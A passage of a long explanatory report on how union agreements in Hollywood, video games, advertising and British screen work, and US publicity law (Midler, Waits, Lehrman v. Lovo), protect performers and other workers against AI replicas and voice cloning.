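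A studio will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub her performance into another language if principal photography, the main period of filming, begins on or after 1 July 2027. A studio that begins filming in June 2027 can still dub her with a replica without asking, even if the film comes out in 2028.

The union acknowledged in 2024 that a studio could use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had agreed to that use before the strike. The 2026 agreement prohibits this wherever the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Studios can presumably still make minor alterations during a strike, since these never required consent.

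Studios must now let only people with a legitimate business need access replicas, and must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent theft and copying. The 2023 agreement had no rules on storage, and the union had pointed members to state privacy laws.

A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats it unless the buyer promises in writing to follow the agreement, including its arbitration rules, and the union accepts that the buyer is financially sound. The union has 21 days to respond and may not withhold approval unreasonably. The union had previously argued that an actor's rights would follow her replica to a new owner, though it admitted that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. The new rule is more practical because it should leave her with someone who can pay if the buyer breaks the terms.

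A producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. This should discourage studios from scanning a whole cast in case the scans prove useful later. But the producer does not have to volunteer the reason when hiring an actor, so an actor who doesn't ask may never learn it. The summary does not list acceptable reasons.

Smaller rules cover audition recordings, biometric data and replicas of children. A studio may use an audition recording only for casting, so it should not build a replica from a rejected actor's tape. It may not use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except in security systems such as a fingerprint lock on set. It also may not use a child's replica to depict nudity or simulated sex.

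The union won the right to written notice when a producer licenses performances to an outside company, for payment, to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public. If the union asks, the producer must meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". A studio need not give notice if it trains its own model, licenses footage to an affiliated company, or supplies a system that the public cannot use. Actors cannot veto a licence and are not guaranteed a share of the money. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an update from the American employment law firm Jackson Lewis, reports that the writers' and directors' unions also obtained notice of training licences in 2026.

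### Synthetic performers

A studio could avoid most of these duties by generating an actor who resembles no real person. Under the 2023 agreement, a producer that wanted to put a synthetic performer in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The producer also needed a real actor's consent if it typed her name into an AI system to borrow a recognisable feature, such as her eyes or her mouth.

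Publicity around Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, made the issue more urgent in 2025. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that observers expected the union to demand a payment equal to a human actor's wage each time a studio used a synthetic performer, an idea people in the industry called the "Tilly Tax". Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider it because its members had not yet used synthetic performers in this way.

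Under the test the two sides settled on, producers declare that they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The agreement does not define this phrase, but it requires comparing the synthetic performer with a digital replica as well as with a live actor. If a studio says that a scene is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why a replica of one of its members could not do it. If the studio used a replica, a real actor would have to consent and would be paid. The test therefore pushes studios that want AI performances towards replicas.

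Producers must follow a fixed timetable for notice and bargaining, which Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects to take about a month. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage a human actor would have earned. If it could seek only that wage, a studio would have little reason to comply, because it would lose no more than it had saved.

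### The vote and the objections

Members approved the agreement on 4 June 2026 by 91.42 per cent to 8.58, with 19.25 per cent of ballots returned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A little under 18 per cent of eligible members therefore voted for it. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, describes undramatic negotiations and a result most people expected. That may explain the low turnout, but the figures are not evidence of whether non-voters were satisfied with the AI terms.

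The 2023 agreement had met louder opposition. In *SAG-AFTRA releases full tentative agreement, amidst growing distrust, criticism* (2023), the socialist news site WSWS called on actors to reject it. It complained, among other things, that voting had begun before members could read the full text. That was a serious drawback because these terms depend heavily on exceptions and definitions that a short summary can leave out.

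Some actors wanted the union to ban AI altogether, and Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, a digest of press coverage, suggests that some members would still see anything less as a failure in 2026. The union responded in 2023 that American labour law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but not over every business decision, and that it was unclear which category many uses of AI fell into. It added that a ban could have unintended consequences because it would not bind companies that have no agreement with the union.

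TheWrap points out that "significant additional value" is a very subjective phrase, but both people it quotes on the test defend it. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, said that the bargaining the test requires lets the union and studios work out rules on real projects and make them more concrete in the next agreement. Crabtree-Ireland argues that the uncertainty itself deters studios, because they cannot know in advance what an arbitrator will decide. His argument is plausible for a studio with a release date to meet, but it would become less so if an early ruling accepted a weak justification, because other studios could then cite that ruling.

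The union may have to accept such a ruling for some time, because this agreement lasts four years instead of the usual three. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed the extra year to make the industry more stable, and the union accepted only after they had made it worthwhile for members. Minimum pay rises by 3 per cent in each of the four years, compared with 7, 4 and 3.5 per cent under the agreement that followed the strike.

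## How do agreements for games, advertising, voice licensing and British screen work differ?

The Hollywood agreement bases pay for a replica on the number of days the actor would have worked. Days are a poor measure for a voice used for thousands of lines in a video game, or for one that a software company licenses to several studios at once. SAG-AFTRA's agreements for games, advertising and voice licensing use other measures and also differ on how far ahead a performer can consent. In Britain, the performers' union Equity reached a provisional deal on replicas only in November 2026.

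### Video games

SAG-AFTRA went on strike against major game companies, including Activision, Electronic Arts and Epic Games, in July 2024. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *SAG-AFTRA Reaches ‘Tentative Agreement’ With Video Game Companies Over AI Protections* attributes the strike to a failure to agree on AI. By March 2025, both sides accepted that a company needed an actor's written consent, based on a reasonably specific description, before using her replica, but they still disagreed about which replicas this rule should cover. SAG-AFTRA published a comparison of the two positions that month, with its own commentary.

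The companies wanted the rules to apply only to work that actors did after the agreement took effect. A company could then have built replicas from years of archived game dialogue, or from an actor's YouTube videos, without asking or paying anyone. The union wrote that the proposal "makes the entire AI protection provision useless".

The companies also wanted the agreement to cover only replicas that were "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. Game actors often play characters whom no listener would connect with them, so the union proposed that business records, such as the actor's contract, should be enough to show whose performance a company had used. The union also feared that a company could escape the rules by blending two actors' voices. Performers who supply characters' movements faced the same risk, because studios almost always blend their work.

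SAG-AFTRA members approved a deal with game companies in July 2025 by 95.04 per cent to 4.96, ending their strike, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. The deal's coverage of replicas looks like a compromise. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's summary of the full text, describes a vocal replica as one that a company creates primarily from an actor's union-covered work. This is close to what the companies proposed in March. If a company uses non-union material instead, or types the actor's name into a generative model, the replica counts as independently created, and the company must usually still get the actor's consent and bargain with her.

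The law firm Davis+Gilbert says the games agreement sets no minimum fee for an independently created replica unless it generates speech during play. So a company that wants to clone a voice from YouTube now generally has to ask permission, but it may be able to pay little. The 2026 film agreement closed a similar gap, but the games agreement runs until 31 October 2028.

For ordinary dialogue, a company pays by the number of lines the replica generates, at roughly ten words a line. In the March proposals, a single sound such as a monster's roar also counted as a line. In those proposals, both sides accepted one payment at scale for every 300 lines or part of 300, so a replica that spoke 6,200 words, or about 620 lines, would earn the actor three payments.

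Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. An actor could hardly check the line count by playing the game, because a large game may contain many lines that most players never hear.

Before the actor consents, the company must also tell her whether the replica will deal with sensitive content, such as profanity or racial slurs. The union notes that companies may omit this disclosure when they hire an actor in person. In a studio she can object to a line when she sees it, but she isn't there when her replica reads one. As in film, a company generally cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires her.

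Some games generate new speech during play. Older games could respond to a player by combining phrases that an actor had recorded. In real-time generation, the replica creates the phrases too, so nobody knows in advance what it will say. In March the companies offered a one-time payment of at least five times scale for unlimited speech. The union wanted five times scale for each year of use and new consent every five years.

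The final minimum for real-time generation is 7.5 times scale, according to Graphic Policy's *The SAG-AFTRA National Board Approves the Interactive Media Agreement* (2025). At one scale payment per 300 lines, this would equal the price of 2,250 ordinary lines, and a popular character could speak more than that within minutes of a game's release. If 7.5 times scale is a one-off payment, the union's March formula would have paid the actor more from the second year onwards.

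Video game actors can suspend their consent during a strike, which stops companies from using their replicas to generate new material, as Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reports. In March the companies had wanted exceptions for games outside the strike and for replicas that were already talking to players, while the union had wanted consent to lapse automatically. The agreed term is weaker than the union's proposal because each actor must choose to suspend consent, and an actor who fears losing future work may hesitate to do so. The 2026 film agreement puts the duty on the studio instead.

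### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, during the strike, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its game Fortnite, using an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice to talk with players. Jones, who voiced the character in the films, had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the replica. SAG-AFTRA nevertheless filed an unfair labour practice charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American collective bargaining law. SAG-AFTRA accused the company of replacing union members' work with AI voices without giving the union notice or a chance to bargain.

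SAG-AFTRA objected on behalf of living actors who had imitated Vader in earlier games and could lose that work. It did not dispute the right of Jones's family to license his voice, but the family could not sign away those actors' separate interest. The union had taken a similar position since March 2023, when, according to its timeline of AI work, it announced that companies must bargain with it before seeking replica rights in individual performers' contracts.

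A charge is only an accusation, which the Board's staff investigate and may dismiss, settle or take to a hearing. How this one ended is unclear, so it can't serve as a precedent for either side. The July 2025 agreement made part of the dispute less pressing, because its minimum rates for real-time generation apply to independently created replicas as well as ordinary ones. A company that added a similar character today would have to pay for the voice it copied, but an impersonator who lost the job would presumably still get nothing.

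### Advertising

SAG-AFTRA negotiated its 2025 commercials contracts with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues (2025), in *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, note that the two sides avoided a strike and that doing so had become rare in entertainment. Members approved the contracts in a vote that closed on 21 May 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

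SAG-AFTRA says advertisers may not use performers' data to train AI without the performers' consent. The film and television agreement gives actors no such right. How well this right protects performers in advertising will depend on when advertisers can ask them to waive it.

The 2025 SAG-AFTRA commercials contracts let advertisers obtain consent for replicas further ahead than film studios can. An advertiser filming a shampoo commercial, for example, can ask the actor at the outset to let her replica appear in later commercials that nobody has yet hired her for. DLA Piper, the firm that led the advertisers' negotiations, sets out the limits in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025). The advertiser must describe the performances, the new commercials must be for the same advertiser and product line, and production must begin within the original commercial's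 maximum period of use, which is now 24 months.

The advertiser owes the performer 1.5 session fees at scale for each commercial in which her replica does work she would otherwise have done in person. A session fee normally pays for a performer's work in making a commercial. The replicated performer also receives use fees when the commercial runs, and holding fees while the advertiser keeps it available, as if she had appeared herself. The advertiser may count one of the session fees towards the use fees.

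If a shampoo commercial using her replica earned use fees equal to four session fees, the advertiser would owe her 1.5 session fees plus those 4, minus the 1 it can deduct. That comes to 4.5 session fees before any holding fees. Three such commercials would earn her 13.5 session fees without her being filmed.

Advertisers can also owe money for a synthetic performer. If one appears in a commercial with at least one human principal performer on camera, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees, plus pension and health contributions calculated as though a person had done the work. If the whole cast is synthetic, the producer and the union instead negotiate the contribution, "if any". SAG-AFTRA says the contracts remove the economic advantages of synthetic performers. This is plausible for mixed casts, but an advertiser that replaces everyone might pay much less, or nothing.

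### Licensing a voice

In January 2024, six months before the games strike, SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company that had worked with several game developers. Under it, the company makes the replica and developers pay to license it.

NAVA's *Replica Studios AMA* (2024), slides from an American voice actors' association, lists separate prices for making a voice and for using it. An actor earns scale for a four-hour recording session and twice scale for a six-hour one. Replica also pays scale if it builds the voice from existing recordings. None of these fees covers using the voice in a game.

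A developer that wants the voice for "scratch" dialogue, the placeholder speech used during a game's development, pays twice scale for two years of unlimited use. Renewing for a third year costs one more payment at scale. An actor who recorded for four hours and licensed her voice to one game for all three years would earn four times scale in total. Using the voice in the released game costs extra, and GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* reports that developers pay for this in blocks of 300 lines or 3,000 words.

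Each consent covers a single game, and the developer must ask again if the details change. Game Developer adds that the replica must be deleted when the project or contract ends, and that Replica may use recordings for training and foundational models for no more than three years and must pay to do so.

Many voice actors were angry about how SAG-AFTRA had reached the deal. The union had announced that "affected members" of the voiceover community had approved it. Many performers responded on social media that nobody had consulted them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Whose voice is it anyway*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland and Sarah Elmaleh, who chaired the union's games negotiating committee, defended the agreement in a letter that SAG-AFTRA published. They wrote that members had been "deeply involved" in the negotiations and that the committee had approved the result unanimously. Both accounts could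 be true, because the committee could approve the deal without a ballot of voice actors. The union then published the full terms.

Some performers also worried about the future of their industry, and good terms for those who sign do not remove that worry. An actor who refuses to license her voice can still lose scratch work to a colleague who accepts, and the agreement does not compensate her.

Later deals give performers more control over each use. In August 2024 the union reached an agreement with Narrativ, a company that lets members license their voices for audio advertisements. *New agreement gives actors control over AI voice replication* reports that brands must give the performer product details and a draft of the advertisement, and that she can approve or reject every use.

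Two months later the union signed an agreement with Ethovox, which was building a general voice model. Approval of each script would be hard to apply to a model trained on many speakers, so the performer's most important decision is whether to allow the training.

### Film and television in Britain

Equity negotiates minimum terms with Pact, the trade body for British film and television producers. By late 2025 they had been talking for about 18 months, and AI training was the hardest issue. Performers called protection against it a "red line" in an open letter with 1,472 signatures, according to the broadcasting news site 4rfv. Pact thought it difficult to agree on protections when the technology's future was so uncertain, according to Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot*. In *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI* (Rumney, 2025), Max Rumney of Pact described the negotiations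 as mostly constructive.

That December, Equity asked members who had worked under the agreements since 2021 whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure better terms. The law firm Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that 99.6 per cent of voters said yes. IBC put turnout at 75.1 per cent of 7,732 eligible members, which implies that about two dozen people voted no. But the ballot was indicative, so it tested opinion and did not legally protect members who refused a scan. Televisual explained that Equity would have needed a second, statutory ballot to provide that protection.

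The threat seems to have helped. BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) reports that Pact made a better offer in January 2026, and that Equity agreed to keep negotiating but warned that it might still hold a statutory ballot. Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* reports that after SAG-AFTRA's members approved their film and television agreement in June, Equity announced that it would accept nothing below this "global industry standard". By then, Equity's members had approved a separate agreement for programmes made for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. That agreement requires informed consent before a producer digitally recreates or reuses a performance.

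Equity and Pact announced their own deal in November. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), relying on a report in The Guardian, gives the main terms. Producers would have to pay performers for using their replicas and get permission for each project. Only people with a legitimate business need could access a replica, and producers could not use one during a strike if its use requires consent. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) adds that the contracts would rule out "blanket consent".

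These terms closely resemble the American ones. Contracts matter more in Britain because it has no general right to one's own image, though Equity is campaigning for one. However, Equity told members that the offer contains no explicit protection against performances being used to train AI. The union had therefore conceded its red line, at least for the next three years.

Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, nevertheless called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business" in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). The American commercials contracts are stronger, at least on training.

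Members voted on the whole package, which also included a 24.1 per cent rise over three years in minimum fees for films with budgets above £50 million and 9 per cent for television, so a vote in favour would be weak evidence that they supported the AI terms. Equity recommended acceptance, and the ballot closed on 30 November. As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether members approved the deal. If they did, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

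It would not cover video games. In October 2026, Equity's *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* warned members about a job that required them to sign over all their rights, let the client train a voice model on their recordings, and accept a single fee. The client could have used the model in a sequel without asking the actor or paying her again. An American company bound by the SAG-AFTRA games agreement would generally need new consent for the sequel.

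The British terms in the table are those of the November offer.

| Agreement | Who consents | To what | For how long | How producers pay | Is training covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US video games, 2025 | The performer | Described uses in one game | That game; she can suspend consent for new material during a strike | By the line; at least 7.5 times scale for real-time speech | Unclear; the main rules concern replicas |
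| US commercials, 2025 | The performer | Described commercials for one advertiser and product line | New production must start within the original commercial's 24-month period of use | 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus use and holding fees | Yes, it needs consent |
| Replica Studios, 2024 | The performer, or the estate | One game per licence | Scratch use for two years, renewable for one | Scale for a four-hour session, then a fee for each licence | Yes, paid and limited to three years |
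| Equity and Pact, 2026 offer | The performer | One project at a time | That project, with no replica use during a strike where consent is required | A payment for use of the replica | No explicit protection |

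## What legal right does a worker have against being copied?

Union agreements bind only the companies that sign them. A worker copied by anyone else must rely on general law, and in the United States the closest fit is the right of publicity. Courts and legislatures created it to stop businesses from using people's names and photographs. Two singers then persuaded judges in California to extend it to imitations.

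### Two singers and their imitators

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made 19 television commercials for Ford, using hit songs of the 1970s. It wanted the original singers but failed to get them in ten cases and hired sound-alikes. After Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, it approached Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years. The agency played her Midler's record of "Do You Want to Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

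In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, the trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but knew of no law against imitating a voice. A federal appeals court disagreed, although Judge Noonan (1988) accepted that neither copyright nor California's publicity statute could help Midler. Copyright protects recordings, not voices. The statute prohibits the unauthorised use of a person's "voice", and the voice in the commercial belonged to Hedwig, the singer who imitated her.

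But California's judges had also protected identity more broadly. They had allowed a racing driver to sue over a cigarette advertisement that showed his distinctive car but not his face. Noonan reasoned that the agency would not have asked for Midler, or told Hedwig to copy her, if it had not valued Midler's voice. He held that a seller commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He declined to condemn every imitation in advertising. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

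Within months, another agency, Tracy-Locke, needed a singer for a Doritos radio commercial modelled on a song by Tom Waits, who publicly refused to do commercials. It chose Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting his imitation of Waits. The commercial's musical director had warned Carter that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. The agency also recorded a safer version with another singer, but its client, Frito-Lay, chose Carter's after the agency promised to cover any damages.

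In *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, the defendants argued that they had copied only Waits's style, which the law does not protect. Judge Boochever (1992) agreed that style is not protected but upheld the verdict, because the jury had been told that people who knew Waits's voice had to believe he was singing, not just be reminded of him. The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for his distress, $75,000 for harm to his reputation and future earnings, and $2 million in punitive damages.

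A good modern clone could often pass that test of similarity, at least with strangers like the listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues. Fame is the harder condition for most workers. Boochever approved an instruction that a voice is widely known if many people across a fairly large area know it, and he did not require Waits to be a superstar. *Voice Misappropriation in California*, by the law firm McPherson LLP, adds that even a celebrity must show that their voice is a sufficient part of their identity.

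Fame mattered in the Midler and Waits cases because the advertisers wanted listeners to think of the singers, and would have gained nothing from an imitation that nobody recognised. A company that clones an unknown narrator wants a clear and pleasant reading without having to pay her for it. Her loss can be just as real, but it fits poorly into a rule designed to protect celebrities.

### What an unknown worker must prove

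In 1902, New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, an unknown teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters. The legislature responded in 1903 with a statute that protects any living person, famous or not, and now covers voices as well. To win a claim over her voice, a worker must show that someone used it in New York for advertising or trade without her written consent.

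California's position is less clear. An unknown narrator would probably lose under the Midler rule, but the state's publicity statute doesn't require fame and sets minimum damages of $750. Whether it covers clones is uncertain. Midler lost her claim under the statute because another woman had sung the song. When a company makes a clone from a narrator's own recordings, no other person is speaking, so a court might treat the result as her voice, or it might treat it as a very good imitation.

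David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, is suing Google in California over a voice in its NotebookLM software, which turns documents into podcast-like conversations. Google has said the voice is based on a professional actor it paid. In October 2026 a judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a claim would fail even if all the alleged facts were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). If Google is right about the actor, Greene may have to show that it deliberately imitated him. Even if Greene wins, the result might not help a narrator whose voice is unknown, because many Americans know his.

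Tennessee has gone further than either state. Its ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", and expressly includes simulations. The person doesn't have to be famous, but the voice must be attributable to her, which may be hard to prove if only her colleagues and clients would know it.

Under the ELVIS Act, companies that supply the technology can also be liable if a tool's main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A site that offers clones of named actors without asking them would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. A general cloning service that asks customers to confirm they have permission could argue that unauthorised copying is not its main purpose, even if some customers lie.

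Other states offer less protection or attach different conditions. Ohio, for instance, protects a voice only if it has commercial value. A working voice artist could probably prove that with her invoices, but a call-centre agent might find it difficult. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national right over digital replicas.

### Two jobs on Fiverr

The fullest American ruling on a cloned worker concerns two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who had steady careers but were not famous. The account below comes from their complaint, as summarised by Judge Oetken (2025) in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* At that stage, he had to assume that their allegations were true.

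In October 2019, someone using the name "tomlsg" contacted Sage on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell services. She asked what her recordings would be used for. He replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, which nobody outside the company would hear, and that they would therefore "not require rights of any sort". She asked again about broadcasting and got the same answer. She received $400. The actors later concluded that "tomlsg" was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software.

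Another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman in May 2020 to make recordings for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would be used only for that project, and asked whether anyone would rearrange them for another use. The user gave him the assurances he wanted, and he delivered the recordings for $1,200.

In July 2023 the two actors heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice on an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk*. The producers had generated it with a Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling his clone as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The company had also played Sage's real recording alongside her clone in a presentation to investors.

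When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that neither voice was popular and that it had removed both. The actors say that the voices remained available and that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. They sued in May 2024, seeking to represent other voice actors as well as themselves.

### The ruling of July 2025

Lovo asked Judge J. Paul Oetken to dismiss every claim. His decision of 10 July 2025 let some continue.

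| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages could form a written contract limiting use |
| New York publicity law | Continues | A recognisable clone can count as a person's voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's recording, played in promotions | Continues | Lovo copied the recording itself, beyond any licence |
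| Copyright, use of recordings in training | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright, speech made by the clones | Dismissed | Copyright allows new recordings that imitate a voice |
| Federal trademark law, false association | Dismissed | The actors' voices were their product, not a brand |
| Federal trademark law, false advertising | Dismissed | A false claim to hold a licence does not misdescribe the product |
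| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's publicity law displaces them |

The contract claim survived because the actors had asked questions before handing over their recordings. New York requires written evidence of contracts that cannot be completed within a year, and Lovo argued that chat messages from anonymous accounts did not qualify. Oetken thought they could, because the messages set out the work, the price and the limits on use, and any symbol can count as a signature if the sender intends it as one.

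Lovo also relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which generally transfer all rights to the buyer. But a separate paragraph on voiceovers gives buyers only basic rights unless they pay extra to use the recording in promotions or broadcast advertisements. Lovo admitted it had not paid extra. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the case a reminder of the dangers of failing to contract properly with non-employees. An actor who accepted a buyer's terms without asking questions would have had a much weaker claim.

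The copyright claims mostly failed because American law protects a recording from being copied but expressly permits a new recording that imitates its sounds. Under copyright, Sage could sue over the clip of her real voice that Lovo played to investors, but neither actor could sue over new sentences spoken by the clones. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, makes the same distinction between copying a fixed recording and simulating a voice.

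Oetken left open whether training on the recordings infringed copyright. The actors had alleged that Lovo used the recordings for training but had not explained, even in general terms, what training involves or what it copies. He thought this might be easy to correct. Lovo, which had argued fair use in a single sentence, could then have made the argument properly. Fair use is the American exception that permits some copying without permission.

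The trademark claim failed because clients paid Lehrman and Sage to read scripts, which made their voices the service itself rather than a sign of its source. The same reasoning would affect most voice artists. Federal trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from, and Oetken accepted that a voice could be one, even for someone who is not a celebrity. Courts have also let celebrities use the law against false endorsements. Waits won on this basis, although the appeals court cancelled the extra $100,000 because it duplicated his other damages.

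He also worried that the actors' argument might let Lehrman sue a newcomer who simply happened to sound like him, because trademark law does not require intent to copy. This is a good reason not to apply trademark law here, but it is a weaker objection to a publicity claim, where the company has built a clone from the actor's own recordings.

Lovo's main argument against the publicity claim was that New York's 2021 law on digital replicas of dead performers implied that replicas of living people were not covered. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image could be a person's "portrait", so the legislature had no need to add living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo from the claim either.

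The weakest part of this ruling is its treatment of the filing deadline. A worker has one year to bring a New York publicity claim, and the year normally starts when the material is first published, even if she does not know about it. Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the actors sued. Oetken let the claim continue because a clone keeps producing new clips, each of which might restart the one-year period. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* describes this reasoning only as arguable. Without it, many workers would lose their claims before discovering their clones. Lehrman, for example, found his three years after he made the recordings.

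Lovo had told subscribers that they could use its voices commercially, but Oetken pointed out that New York's publicity law could make subscribers liable as well as Lovo. The subscribers had therefore bought something worth less than Lovo had promised, and the actors could sue under consumer protection law over the business they lost as a result.

The judge decided only which claims could succeed if the actors proved their allegations. He reached no conclusion about what Lovo did, and his reasoning does not bind other courts. The actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025), nevertheless called the ruling "a spectacular victory" and predicted that a jury would reach the same conclusions as the judge.

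### Bankruptcy

Lehrman and Sage filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025. Lovo again asked for dismissal, and Judge Oetken set a hearing for 16 June 2026. On 27 May, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, as Whitford (2026) reports in *Lovo files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in US amid AI voice-cloning lawsuit*. In a Chapter 7 case, a court-supervised trustee sells the company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, as Lovo stated in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day and cancelled all its deadlines, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

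Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, Bloomberg Law reports in *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Those assets would cover the liabilities almost fourteen times over, but Lovo evidently put no large value on the voice actors' class action against it. The Miami Herald reports that the court listed the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing. Both can be true if the assets are hard to sell.

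There was no sign by 5 December 2026 that the lawsuit had resumed. The bankruptcy leaves open whether Lovo broke the law, and Chapter 7 does not cancel a company's debts as it can a person's. But a judgment against a company with no money would be worth little to the actors.

The fate of the voice models is also unclear. A trustee can generally sell a bankrupt company's software, but cannot give the buyer better rights than the company had. Anyone who bought the Kyle Snow voice and offered it to New Yorkers would still need Lehrman's written consent. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), writing for bankruptcy lawyers, ask how to value training data that comes with contractual restrictions, and say the drafters of the bankruptcy code did not foresee assets of this kind. A trustee might decide the voices are not worth the legal risk and abandon them, but that would not delete the models.

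Other cases have not filled the gap. In February 2026, a voice actor and a Texas company that sells car-washing products told a court that they were close to settling a dispute over an AI voiceover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actor, Company Request Stay to Settle AI Voice-Over Suit* (2026). A settlement may compensate the actor, but it would give other workers no ruling to rely on. Book narrators and others are suing Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI, and both companies asked judges in summer 2026 to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

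### Style and method

Lehrman and Sage had a claim because New York's statute lists "voice". It does not list a worker's way of writing, diagnosing a fault or calming an angry customer, which is the valuable part of most office workers' replicas.

Suppose an insurance company builds an employee digital twin from a claims assessor's emails and reports. The twin has learned which documents she checks first and what makes her suspicious. American copyright law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however original, so it does not protect her approach. It may protect the wording of her reports, but her employer probably owns that copyright. A twin that applies her method in new wording is therefore unlikely to infringe any copyright she owns.

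The right of publicity might help if the company put the worker's name on her twin. But New York's law covers only advertising and trade, and Oetken described a trade use as one that would draw business to the firm. She could have a claim if the company invited customers to "ask Maria", but probably not if only her colleagues consulted the twin. The company could also avoid the question by giving the twin a different name.

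Freelance writers are a little better protected because they often keep the copyright in their work, and can object if a developer copies it to make a model tuned to their style. They would still have to overcome a fair use defence. Oetken cited a June 2025 decision in which another federal judge held that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use. If the training was lawful, writers cannot object merely because the model's new text sounds like theirs. Waits's own lawyer conceded at trial that style was not protected.

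The case for changing this rule is that imitation has become quick and cheap. Carter spent ten years learning to sound like Waits, while Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate authors at a median cost of $81 per author. When imitators were rare and slow, people could still earn a living from a style the law didn't protect.

People learn their trades by imitation. A junior assessor copies a senior one, and a legal right over working methods could let the senior assessor, or a former employer, stop the junior from working. The US Copyright Office recommended in 2024 that a new federal right over digital replicas not cover artistic style.

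A right over style might not stay with the worker. Oetken described a case in which the Cousteau Society stopped Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business, because Cousteau had assigned his rights to the society. If workers could sell a right over their working methods, employers would probably ask for it in the employment contract. Office workers would benefit more from a rule about what employers may do with a replica than from a new property right that they would have to sign away.

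### China, Denmark and Britain

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court considered whether a company that owns a voice artist's recordings may also clone her voice, a question American courts have hardly touched. The artist, identified as Ms Yin, had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave them to a software company, which used them to make a text-to-speech voice. Ms Yin later found that voice in online videos.

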